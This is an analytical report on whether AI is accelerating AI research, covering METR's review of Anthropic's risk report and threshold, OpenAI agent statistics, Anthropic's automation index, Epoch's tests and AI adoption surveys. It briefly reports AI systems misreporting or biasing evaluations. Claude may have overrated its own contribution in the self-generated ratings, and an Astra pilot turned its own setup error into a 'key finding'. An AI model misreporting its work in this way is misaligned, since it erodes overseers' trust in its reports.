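Anthropic had already published an estimate of how much AI speeds up its research, which METR thought too reassuring. The company's August 2026 risk report said that AI made its research significantly faster but, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarises it, not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. METR also read a private version of the report. Brinsa reports that this version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought the estimate more likely too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

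The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute this to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a filing to investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing of 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models rather than on what it has observed.

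The August report compared the current pace of Anthropic's research with what it would be without AI, whereas METR compared it with the pace in the past. If good ideas get harder to find, research without AI would now be slower than it used to be. AI could then be doubling the pace relative to research without it, even if the measured pace had less than doubled.

METR (2026) had already objected to Anthropic's reasoning in May, when it found that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and METR thought it overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating all of it. Anthropic's published estimates of the speed-up then rose quickly. Mowshowitz notes that the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report,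 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, and that a later one for a Haiku model gave about 1.7.

### Reasoning training, a year late

A rival explanation doesn't require AI assistance. After METR's report came out, nostalgebraist (2024) argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, that the 2024 speed-up in Epoch's index was a speed-up at one company. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, its slope roughly doubled, and its models held the record for a while. Anthropic's slope didn't change in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025, a change visible in both Epoch's public scores and the AECI. Each company has therefore sped up once. If AI had added a second acceleration on top of the first, the record would now be rising four times as fast as it did before 2024, and it isn't. Anthropic's break may be the gain from large-scale reasoning training, arriving a year or so after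 OpenAI's.

The public record fits the catching-up explanation well, since it has followed one straight line since September 2024, with no other bend when Anthropic sped up. OpenAI's AECI scores fit too. They rose from 127 for GPT-4o to 149 for o3 eleven months later, or about 24 points a year, and Anthropic's rate of 29 points a year is only about a fifth faster. OpenAI's figure includes the one-off jump from reasoning training, so its sustained rate may have been lower. Catching up would also account for much of the drop in the ratio from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other developers, because OpenAI's early speed-up raises the baseline. However, catching up alone would bring the ratio down to about 1, so it doesn't fully explain the 1.4.

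The weakness of this explanation is that Anthropic was already using RL before late 2025. Between June 2024 and February 2025, it replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 3.6 and then 3.7, which could already reason in writing before answering. AECI scores rose by 10 points over those eight months while pretraining loss hardly moved, so the gain came almost entirely from later stages of training. That is 15 points a year, exactly the old trend. The explanation therefore holds only if Anthropic scaled up RL enormously in late 2025, which it may well have done. The obvious way to check would be to look at how much compute went into RL and pretraining. METR saw those figures, but they are among the most commercially sensitive.

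METR and nostalgebraist largely agree on how the speed-up began, since METR thinks that factors other than AI probably mattered in late 2025, but they disagree about what keeps it going. If AI assistance was a small factor in October 2025 and accounted for 80% of the speed-up a year later, the other factors must have faded by about as much as AI's contribution grew, because the scores stayed near one straight line of 29 points a year. That could happen, because the boost from moving compute into RL is temporary, and dprkay thinks RL's share is already very high. But it would be a coincidence that nostalgebraist's explanation doesn't require, and METR's reasons for believing it happened are redacted.

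If reasoning training explains the whole speed-up, then in 2027 Anthropic's pace should settle or slow as the gains from moving compute into RL run out, and other companies should make the same jump once and then stop accelerating. If AI assistance is now driving the speed-up, Anthropic's pace should hold or rise in 2027 even though RL has little room left to grow.

### The Mythos jump

One unusually good model could also explain the higher scores, if progress before and after it continued at the old rate. Claude Mythos Preview, from spring 2026, was far ahead of its predecessors, and Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human research. If Anthropic used an unusual amount of compute to train it, the jump could be temporary, and later models would improve at closer to the old rate. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looks only at public models can make a case for this explanation.

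One model at the end of a short series can greatly change the slope. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the document that Anthropic published with Mythos Preview, gives the slopes for different starting points. Measured from Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. Measured from Opus 4.6, which came out about two months before Mythos Preview, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28, but that period is too short to support a forecast.

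METR argues that Mythos was not a lone jump, because Anthropic's unreleased models score too high. After a single jump, later models should lie on a line parallel to the old trend but higher, and the unreleased models lie above that line. Scores that Anthropic has since published allow a rough version of the same test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140 in February 2025, and at 15 points a year Anthropic would have reached about 166 by November 2026. The slopes above imply that Mythos Preview was 5 to 9 points ahead of the old trend, so a single jump would raise the expected score to between 171 and 175.

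| | AECI score, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Old pace, no jump | 166 |
| Old pace plus the Mythos jump | 171–175 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (public) | 179.4 |
| Unreleased November model | 186.3 |

The public model scores 4 to 8 points above what a jump alone predicts, which could still be partly noise. The unreleased model scores 11 to 15 points above, which is much harder to dismiss as noise. Both comparisons assume that a point at the top of the AECI represents as much progress as a point lower down, and the gap between the AECI and Epoch's index gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

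A jump and a faster pace can also both be real. dprkay redrew METR's graph in several ways and got a good fit by adding a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. dprkay also tried starting the steeper line ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, because researchers need time to learn to use a new model and training the next one takes months. This raised the ratio to 1.69. The slope for the smaller Opus models alone is steeper still, at 34.8 points a year, but dprkay suspects that this is partly catching up, because Anthropic can now train them on a Mythos model's output. The smaller models can't keep improving at that rate, or they would soon overtake the larger ones.

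dprkay's tentative conclusion is that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. If so, the pace is still rising, and METR's single straight line since October 2025 averages over the change. The same post allows that the pattern may be noise that happens to match what people expected, given how wide the error bars are. It also raises the possibility that indices like the AECI tend to produce straight lines whatever the models do, because researchers write new benchmarks in response to the latest models and developers then train for those benchmarks.

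### One rise in slope or a feedback loop

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, argues that Anthropic would need a growing amount of AI help just to sustain 29 points a year, even though a steady rate looks like a one-time increase in the pace of progress. Each improvement in training methods is harder to find than the last, and Anthropic used to make up for this by hiring more people and buying more compute. At twice the pace, it uses up the easier ideas twice as fast, while its human workforce grows at about the same rate as before, so AI has to make up the difference.

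Cotra also uses the overall speed-up to estimate how much help researchers are getting. Training compute is growing no faster than before, so for overall progress to double, training efficiency has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as it did. Finding more efficient methods takes both researchers' labour (L) and compute for experiments (K). In a simple economic model that gives the two equal weight, research output is proportional to √(L × K). If K grows as it did before, tripling the output takes nine times the labour. The next table applies this calculation to METR's whole range, assuming that AI causes 80% of the speed-up and that efficiency used to supply half of all progress.

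| Overall pace | Pace from AI help alone | Efficiency must improve | Labour must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.24× | 1.5× as fast | 2.2× as much |
| 2× | 1.8× | 2.6× as fast | 6.8× as much |
| 3× | 2.6× | 4.2× as fast | 18× as much |

Cotra adds an allowance for ideas getting harder to find and arrives at around 10 times for METR's central estimate, as if every researcher had ten days to work for each calendar day. This is close to the gain of about 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report for themselves.

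A tenfold gain is hard to believe because, by Amdahl's law, AI would have to speed up more than nine-tenths of a researcher's work, and METR found that people still have to take part in all the most important contributions to training. Staff reports aren't strong evidence for it either, since METR has criticised Anthropic's surveys and has found in earlier research that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions. The true speed-up may be nearer the top row of the table, where AI only has to double the value of researchers' work. Or experiments may depend less on compute than the model assumes, so that a smaller gain in labour could produce the same speed-up. The calculation shows how much has to be true inside Anthropic for the central figures to hold, but it doesn't refute METR's estimate.

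The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, accepted METR's figures without adjustment and changed its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone now speeds progress up to 1.7 times its past rate (1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9 is 1.72). That is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave a less than 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

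Their main milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than stop using AI researchers. They estimated its date in several ways, some of which leave out any further speed-up from automation.

| Method | Further speed-up from automation | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste (skill at choosing what to work on) | No | July or September 2027 |
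| Extend the level of automation at Anthropic | No | Late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | No | Mid-2028 |
| Full model, given a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | Yes | February 2027 (median) |

The feedback loop makes the date five to seven months earlier than under the first method, though some of that difference arises because the full model usually starts from a higher level of research taste. When Lifland and colleagues also required the model to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, its date moved later. All the forecasters now think the milestone will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The loop matters more after the milestone. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028, and it is hard to see how that could follow so quickly unless AI researchers sped up progress enormously.

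These forecasts are not further evidence that progress has accelerated, because the group names METR's report as the biggest single reason for its November revision, and any error in METR's figures carries over. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because of METR's time horizons. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's forecasts had hardly changed. The forecasters' model gave METR's estimate less than a 4% chance, so either the model or the estimate may be wrong, and METR's own range goes down to 1.3. The forecasters looked for errors in the model and reached no strong conclusion.

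Others drew very different conclusions from the study. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites it as one reason to expect AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Mowshowitz found the result unsurprising, though Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a survey of the reactions, also has a section on the many sceptics. Naam thinks forecasts of this kind go wrong at an earlier step, the assumption that progress on benchmarks carries over to the messier work inside AI companies.

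Another year of scores should distinguish a one-time rise in Anthropic's pace from a loop, if the AECI remains a usable measure. Suppose the pace stays at 29 points a year in one case and climbs steadily from 29 to 58 over the next twelve months in the other. After six months, scores would have risen by 14.5 points in the first case and about 18 in the second, a difference no larger than the differences between successive models that people already argue about. After a year, they would have risen by 29 and 43.5 points.

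## AI agents in real research work

If AI is speeding up its own development, the people who build it should be working differently. METR thinks AI assistance explains most of the speed-up at Anthropic but could publish little of the evidence. OpenAI has released more detail about its own staff in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (6 September 2026) and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026). Most of its figures describe how much its researchers use AI agents (models that carry out a task on their own with tools such as a code editor), and only a few describe what the agents achieve.

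### Agents, code and experiments at OpenAI

At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher made little use of coding agents. Willison (2026) reads OpenAI's chart as showing use worth about $50 a day in April, $150 in June and $600 in late August. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) puts the figure at $2,400 by October. These amounts are what an outside customer would pay for the same use, and OpenAI's own costs may be much lower. The table adds running times, the latest from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). An agent-workday is eight hours of one agent running.

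| | Mid-August | October |
|---|---|---|
| Daily agent use, median researcher | $600 | $2,400 |
| Daily agent use, 90th percentile | $7,000 | $23,000 |
| Agent-workdays per researcher per day | 3.1 | 5.7 |

Median spending quadrupled in about two months, which fits Emberson's finding in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Average running time rose only 1.8-fold. Comparing a median with an average is rough, but it suggests that an hour of agent time cost about twice as much in October as in August. OpenAI says that spending can rise when researchers switch to more expensive models or when the models' behavior changes. Some of the growth in spending therefore doesn't reflect growth in use.

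The August figure measures running time, although Fortune (2026) described it as more than three days of research output for each day that people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times the running time yields 3.1 times the scientific output. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to the total. The Rundown AI also notes that OpenAI's "researchers" include people in support roles.

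Lines of code have a similar weakness. In July, METR (2026) cited Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview had increased the amount of code its staff merged into their projects eightfold, but found it hard to convert that increase into a gain in research productivity. An agent may write 800 lines where a person would have written 100, or write a program for a quick test that nobody would otherwise have bothered to run. METR's central estimate is that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, which is far less than the increase in code.

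The number of experiments run is a closer measure of research progress than the amount of code written, and it is harder to increase. In August, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per active experimenter than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. Even a modest increase could have set this record, and OpenAI adds that its compute also grew significantly over the period. Agents can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the company still needs available chips to run it.

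An episode in August suggests that chips were already the tighter limit. OpenAI restricted work on its new Astra model for security reasons, and within a week the Astra-class share of the RL compute it was tracking fell by 59%. Researchers used about 85% of the freed compute on other models, so they evidently had plenty of experiments waiting. If that is typical, agents that only write code faster will lengthen the queue of experiments, and agents can speed up research much more by helping people choose better experiments or waste fewer runs. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its figures for agent use.

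Agents seem to save researchers time. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal help channel also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the questions moved to.

Besides code and experiments, OpenAI's November report tracks a third output, the company's own version of the ECI, which is the only one of the three that measures how good the resulting models are. On Epoch's public ECI, GPT-6 Astra was still close to the trend line that reasoning models have followed since 2024. This is weak evidence about the effect of the agents, because OpenAI probably did much of the work on Astra before June, when total agent running time was still below total human working time.

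Staff put a surprisingly modest value on the agents when OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep them for three months. The median answer among 101 people was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute. If 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 without, agents multiply each person's work by about 1.7. Under the formula Cotra used for Anthropic, in which research output is proportional to √(labour × compute), this would increase output 1.3-fold, and the answer about compute implies a 1.2-fold increase. Cotra estimated that AI made labour at Anthropic worth about ten times as much. The survey question was hypothetical and the companies differ, but the gap between 1.7 and 10 is a reason to be careful with either figure.

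The same staff reported frustration and unease. In interviews, according to The Rundown AI, they complained of "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgment. They credited people with the ideas OpenAI sampled from those behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. If they are right, a backlog of human work can't fully explain OpenAI's recent pretraining gains, although those gains began in February, months before most researchers relied on agents.

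### Success on delegated tasks

Success rates come closer to measuring capability. OpenAI sorts the tasks researchers give agents by how long a person would need, and an AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded. Between March and October 2026, the share of tasks that agents completed without human help rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

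OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system finishes only 35% of day-long tasks unaided, but OpenAI's definition allows for human help. In the six months before September, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI's next goal is an automated researcher by March 2028.

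The success rates rose a great deal, but the agents may not have improved by as much, because researchers choose what to delegate. Agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, and 25% of the time when they wrote code for running finished models. If researchers delegated only these two jobs, and monitoring went from 20% of the tasks to 60%, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% with the same agents. OpenAI saw a notable increase in monitoring between January and August, and it warns that changes in delegation could explain part of the improvement.

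The figures could also understate the improvement. OpenAI also has evidence that people give agents vaguer and more ambitious jobs as they come to trust them, so a two-hour task in October might be harder than one in March. The published rates don't show which effect is larger. OpenAI could find out by keeping a sample of the March tasks and giving them to each new agent, scored in the same way.

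OpenAI's September report also left tasks with uncertain outcomes out of its success rates. A passing test is easy to classify, but it may take weeks to learn whether an agent's suggestion for a new training method was any good. If most of the excluded tasks are of the second kind, the rates describe the work that is easier to judge. Even perfect figures for March and October would give only one rate of improvement. To show acceleration, OpenAI would need comparable figures from before March, when its researchers used agents so little that there was much less to measure.

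### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic instead measures how much of its research and development AI carries out. Its index covers 378 kinds of task, weighted by the human working time they take. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026 and that none of the work was fully autonomous. In February, Claude led less than 1%. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

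A count of tasks above a threshold can jump when the underlying change is small, so the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months doesn't necessarily reflect a large improvement in AI. Suppose that Claude leads a task when it does more than 50% of the work, and that in February its share was spread evenly between 10% and 50% across tasks. It would then have led none of them. If its share rose by 10 percentage points on every task, it would lead a quarter of them, and a second rise of the same size would take that to half. The index is therefore a better measure of how far automation has got than of how fast AI is improving. Some of the rise may also come from staff learning to give broader prompts.

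Claude also generated some of the ratings, and it could have overrated its own contribution. In Epoch AI's November test, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. A constant bias would distort the 26% much more than the direction of change. But a newer Claude may rate tasks differently from an older one, so the trend would be more convincing if people checked the same sample of tasks at each date. The index also can't be compared with OpenAI's success rates, because an agent can lead a task under supervision and still need the help that OpenAI counts against it.

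### Ramez Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Naam argued that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do in practice, using OpenAI's new figures and similar ones that Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam estimated the 80% time horizon on internal work at each company, then used each model's ECI score to estimate its time horizon on METR's tasks. The ECI-based horizon was 33 times as long as the internal one for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. The scenario *AI 2027* had implied horizons 111 and 114 times as long as the internal ones.

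For the best model available on 1 September, the conversion gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend predicted.

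OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check, because METR's formula, ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t, can be solved with two success rates for each model, which give its two unknowns, α and β. The logarithmic midpoints of OpenAI's two bands are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| Internal horizon at OpenAI | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6× |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3× |

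The 16 minutes are close to Naam's figure. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found in November, would have grown nearly fourfold in those seven months, so Naam is right that internal horizons have grown more slowly. The size of the difference depends heavily on the success rate used. At 50%, the horizon on internal work doubled about every five months, while at 80% it barely grew.

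The 80% figures are also fragile, because they come from extending the curve to tasks about a tenth as long as those in the data. If agents had completed 50% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would be 36 minutes instead of 16. Naam had more data than these two bands, but any 80% horizon estimated from noisy logs has some version of this problem.

Critics objected that the ECI is a poor starting point for the comparison, and they have a point about the largest ratios. In November, METR directly measured the 50% horizon of the best models at about a working week. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 18% of its 50% horizon. If the same ratio holds for the newer models, their 80% horizon is about 7 hours, not 26.7, which is about 36 times OpenAI's 12 minutes rather than 133 times. That gap is still very large, and it agrees well with Naam's ratio for matched models.

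The definition of success matters more than the choice of index. OpenAI's figures count only tasks agents finish without help, but a researcher may step in because the plan has changed or because a hint saves an hour. Anthropic's study of its customers found the opposite of Naam's result. Through the developer interface, Claude succeeded half the time on tasks of about 3.5 hours, almost twice METR's estimate for Claude at the time. On the Claude.ai website, the figure was about 19 hours. Customers there can split up a job and correct Claude along the way, and they tend to bring tasks they expect to work. Horizons measured in real use can look much longer or much shorter than METR's, depending on who picks the tasks and whether help counts.

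Another reply is that company logs contain impossible tasks. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug in a system it can't access, or to make an unworkable idea work. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, and METR takes most of its human times from people who succeeded. If more than a fifth of requests at every length are impossible, no agent can reach an 80% success rate at any length. The next table repeats the calculation for OpenAI, assuming that the same share of tasks in both bands was impossible.

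| Share of impossible tasks | 80% horizon on the rest, March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3× |
| 15% | 17 minutes | 33 minutes | 1.9× |
| 30% | 25 minutes | 77 minutes | 3.1× |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 4.5 hours | 5.3× |

Impossible requests can't plausibly explain the whole gap in horizon length. Naam's ratio of 33 implies that OpenAI's model should manage tasks of more than six hours, and even if half of all requests were impossible, the corrected horizon would be 4.5 hours. But if only 30% were impossible, the internal horizon would have grown almost as fast as METR's, which would undermine the claim about growth. OpenAI's researchers may well send agents that many impossible requests, particularly if vague ones count, but finding out would require a careful reading of the logs.

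Critics also suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies that Naam studied. Its unreleased models do score well above its public ones, but to explain a factor of 33, its lead would have to be about five doublings, or a year and a half of progress at METR's latest rate. A lead at Anthropic also couldn't explain why OpenAI's own models do so much worse on OpenAI's work than you would expect from their benchmark scores.

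The gap in level therefore looks real, though its size is uncertain. It roughly fits METR's earlier finding that agents do worse on messy tasks and when people judge the work as a whole. The evidence that internal progress is slow is weaker, because it covers only a few months and depends on the success rate and on how many requests were hopeless. If the gap is growing, the speed-up in benchmark scores since 2024 has only partly carried over to AI research, and forecasts that extend METR's trend to that research will predict capabilities too early.

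### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Company logs are hard to interpret because the tasks change and outsiders can't read the logs. Epoch AI avoided part of this problem by testing models on work that its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), published in October, reports the results of one round. Epoch graded each piece of work against the requirements it uses for employees, and a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

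Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. Hong and colleagues stress that this doesn't mean AI was 65% of the way to automating the work. The models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A colleague would have to notice this mistake before they could use the report's other results.

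In the November round, none of six models met Epoch's standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82%. The two models have similar ECI scores, so the index doesn't capture a difference that matters a good deal at work. Two Claude models did perform as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and overlook the most important findings.

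Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points between two rounds published less than a month apart, while OpenAI's did not change. Neither result is strong evidence about the pace of progress, because there are few tasks and people grade them by hand. Epoch also removes tasks once models can do them. Before the October round it dropped a basic chart-making task, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing solved tasks keeps the test difficult but lowers the average, so models could improve steadily for a year while the score stayed at 65%. OpenAI's success rates may instead overstate progress, if its researchers increasingly delegate the tasks that agents do well.

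The results also fit the steady-engineering argument, in which usefulness jumps while capability rises steadily. Work that meets 65% or even 82% of the requirements still needs a person to find and fix the faults, which may take as long as doing the whole job themselves. Hong and colleagues expect a larger economic effect as models pass 100% on one task after another.

### Mathematical problems as evidence

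The models' record in mathematics is far better. In 2026 OpenAI announced advances on long-unsolved problems in fields such as geometry, cryptography and complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires. On 6 October it released more results from an internal model, along with formal versions of many of the proofs, which a computer can check step by step. OpenAI also reported a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of that benchmark, in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement.

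These results are strong evidence of high capability. A model couldn't have recalled the proof of an open problem from its training data, because nobody had written one, and a checked proof doesn't depend on a scoring scale or a grader's opinion. The results are also evidence that AI capability has grown since 2023, not just AI use, because using that year's models more couldn't have produced such proofs.

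Measuring a rate of progress takes at least two measurements on the same scale, and an open problem gives only one, the date it was solved. The number of years a problem has been open can't serve as the scale, because some problems stay open when they resist every known method and others when few people have tried them. If AI solves a problem posed in 1980 in September and one posed in 1950 in November, it has not necessarily improved in between.

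Another difficulty is that results depend on how many attempts a model gets. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a certain theorem each time it tries. Ten attempts give it about a 10% chance of at least one proof, and 500 attempts give it more than 99%. A company can thus make success almost certain by spending 50 times as much on the same model, provided that a proof checker can identify a correct proof. A sudden run of solved problems might therefore reflect better models, a larger budget or a decision to use existing models for mathematics. To separate these explanations, one would need to know how many problems the company tried, how often it failed and how much compute it used.

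The timing of announcements adds to the confusion. OpenAI released its October results together, regardless of when its model found them, and a company that publishes several months of proofs at once will appear to have made a leap. A count of results made on the day of release would also have been too high, because OpenAI later corrected some of them. On 7 October, it withdrew three manuscripts after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that relied on it, and it revised fourteen others.

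Mathematicians could measure the pace of progress by giving every new model the same amount of compute to work on a fixed list of open problems chosen in advance. The list would have to be long and vary widely in difficulty, so that each generation of models solved some problems and left others unsolved. FrontierMath Tier 4 can measure little further progress, since a model that scores 98% can gain at most two more points.

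Even a reliable rate for mathematics would not apply to AI research. A proof checker can reject a wrong argument in seconds, but testing a new training method requires expensive chips, and people may disagree about what the result means. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra's record in mathematics did not extend to software engineering, which is much closer to the daily work of an AI company.

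## Adoption surveys, usage data and revenue

Measuring AI adoption, as opposed to capability, requires surveys, payment records and company accounts. Estimates of the share of organisations that use AI range from about 20% to 88%, mainly because definitions of "organisation" and "use" vary between sources.

### Counting the businesses that use AI

The 88% figure comes from Stanford HAI's AI Index. The table compares it with surveys by the US Census Bureau and Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, and with payment records from Ramp, a corporate card and bill payment company. The latest US survey figure is from a government working paper, as reported by TechInformed. The EU series is from The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat*, and the Ramp data is from Kharazian (2026), *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*.

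| Measure | Sample | What counts as adoption | Latest figure | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index | Organisations worldwide | Regular use in at least one business function | 88% (2026 report) | Lower |
| US Census Bureau | All US businesses with employees | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | Just over 21% (second quarter of 2026) | 18% (around the end of 2025) |
| Eurostat | EU businesses with 10 or more employees | Use of at least one AI technology | 20.0% (2025) | 13.5% (2024) |
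| Ramp | US businesses that use Ramp | A payment for an AI product during the month | 56.8% (October 2026) | 44.8% (October 2025) |

The AI Index figure is high partly because an organisation needs to do very little to count as an adopter. The consultancy McKinsey, which supplies data to the index, got a similar result in its own 2026 survey. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 1,719 people in 97 countries answered, and nearly nine in ten reported regular AI use in at least one business function. More than a third of respondents worked at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, where one marketing team regularly using a chatbot is enough for the whole organisation to count.

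Most US businesses are small, and the Census Bureau's headline figure counts a firm with five employees as much as one with 50,000. In the Bureau's working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), 18% of firms used AI, but those firms had 32% of all employees. (This doesn't mean that 32% of employees used it.)

Answers to the Census survey also depend on how the question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services". It now asks about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that uses AI only to write advertisements could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

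We can roughly separate the effect of the new wording from real growth. About 9% of firms said yes to the old question at the end of June 2025. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts growth at 68% for the year to September. At that rate, about 11% would have said yes to the old question by mid-December, whereas 18% said yes to the new one. The new wording therefore added about 7 percentage points, more than the previous year's growth. The writer Poleg charts the two wordings as separate lines so that readers don't mistake the jump for growth.

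Ramp's figures don't depend on survey answers, but they miss free tools and anything a business buys without using Ramp, and they include subscriptions that nobody uses. The sample is more than 85,000 businesses that chose a fairly new financial technology company, so they may be quick to try other new software too. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) compares its own March estimate of 50.4% with the US government's 18.9%. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, describes Ramp's September figure as more than half of "all businesses", although it covers only Ramp's customers.

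The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that 20% of EU businesses use at least one AI technology, but only 11.8% use the most common kind, which analyses written language. Overall use ranges from 5.2% of businesses in Romania to 42% in Denmark. Businesses in both countries can buy largely the same models, so most of the eightfold gap must come from something other than AI capability, such as the mix of industries or the skills of staff.

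Figures for individuals are also inconsistent. Stanford HAI reports that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, reached 53% of the population within three years, but also that the United States ranks 24th, with 28.3%. If that ranking is right, most countries are below 28.3% and the worldwide average could hardly be 53%, so the two figures almost certainly come from different measures. Allen cites a US survey from November 2025 in which about 41% of people used generative AI for work. Use at work can't exceed use for all purposes, so this survey and Stanford HAI's US figure must define use differently or cover different people.

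### How deeply businesses use it

Ramp's index counts a business once whether it buys one subscription or runs agents all day. Ramp announced in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* that it would also track spending per employee, because the share of businesses using AI was "rapidly approaching 100%". That share is still only 57%, even among Ramp's own customers, but the new data show much more about how heavily businesses use AI.

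In October 2026, the median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI, while the top 1% of firms spent $10,200, 625 times as much. TechInformed reported a gap of roughly 620 times in July, so typical firms aren't catching up. Kharazian calculates that 1% of businesses account for 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn in Ramp's data. If those firms cut their spending by 10%, the total would fall by 8%, and the other firms would have to spend 40% more to offset it. AI revenue can therefore rise or fall sharply while spending at most businesses barely changes.

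Spending is also concentrated within firms. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer support's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, the clearest sign in Ramp's data that AI is spreading beyond programming.

Agents are a better sign of deep use than subscriptions, because a business has to trust them with whole tasks. Stanford HAI found that in nearly every business function, fewer than 10% of organisations were deploying agents. AI companies are far ahead. By August, agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour worked by employees, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026).

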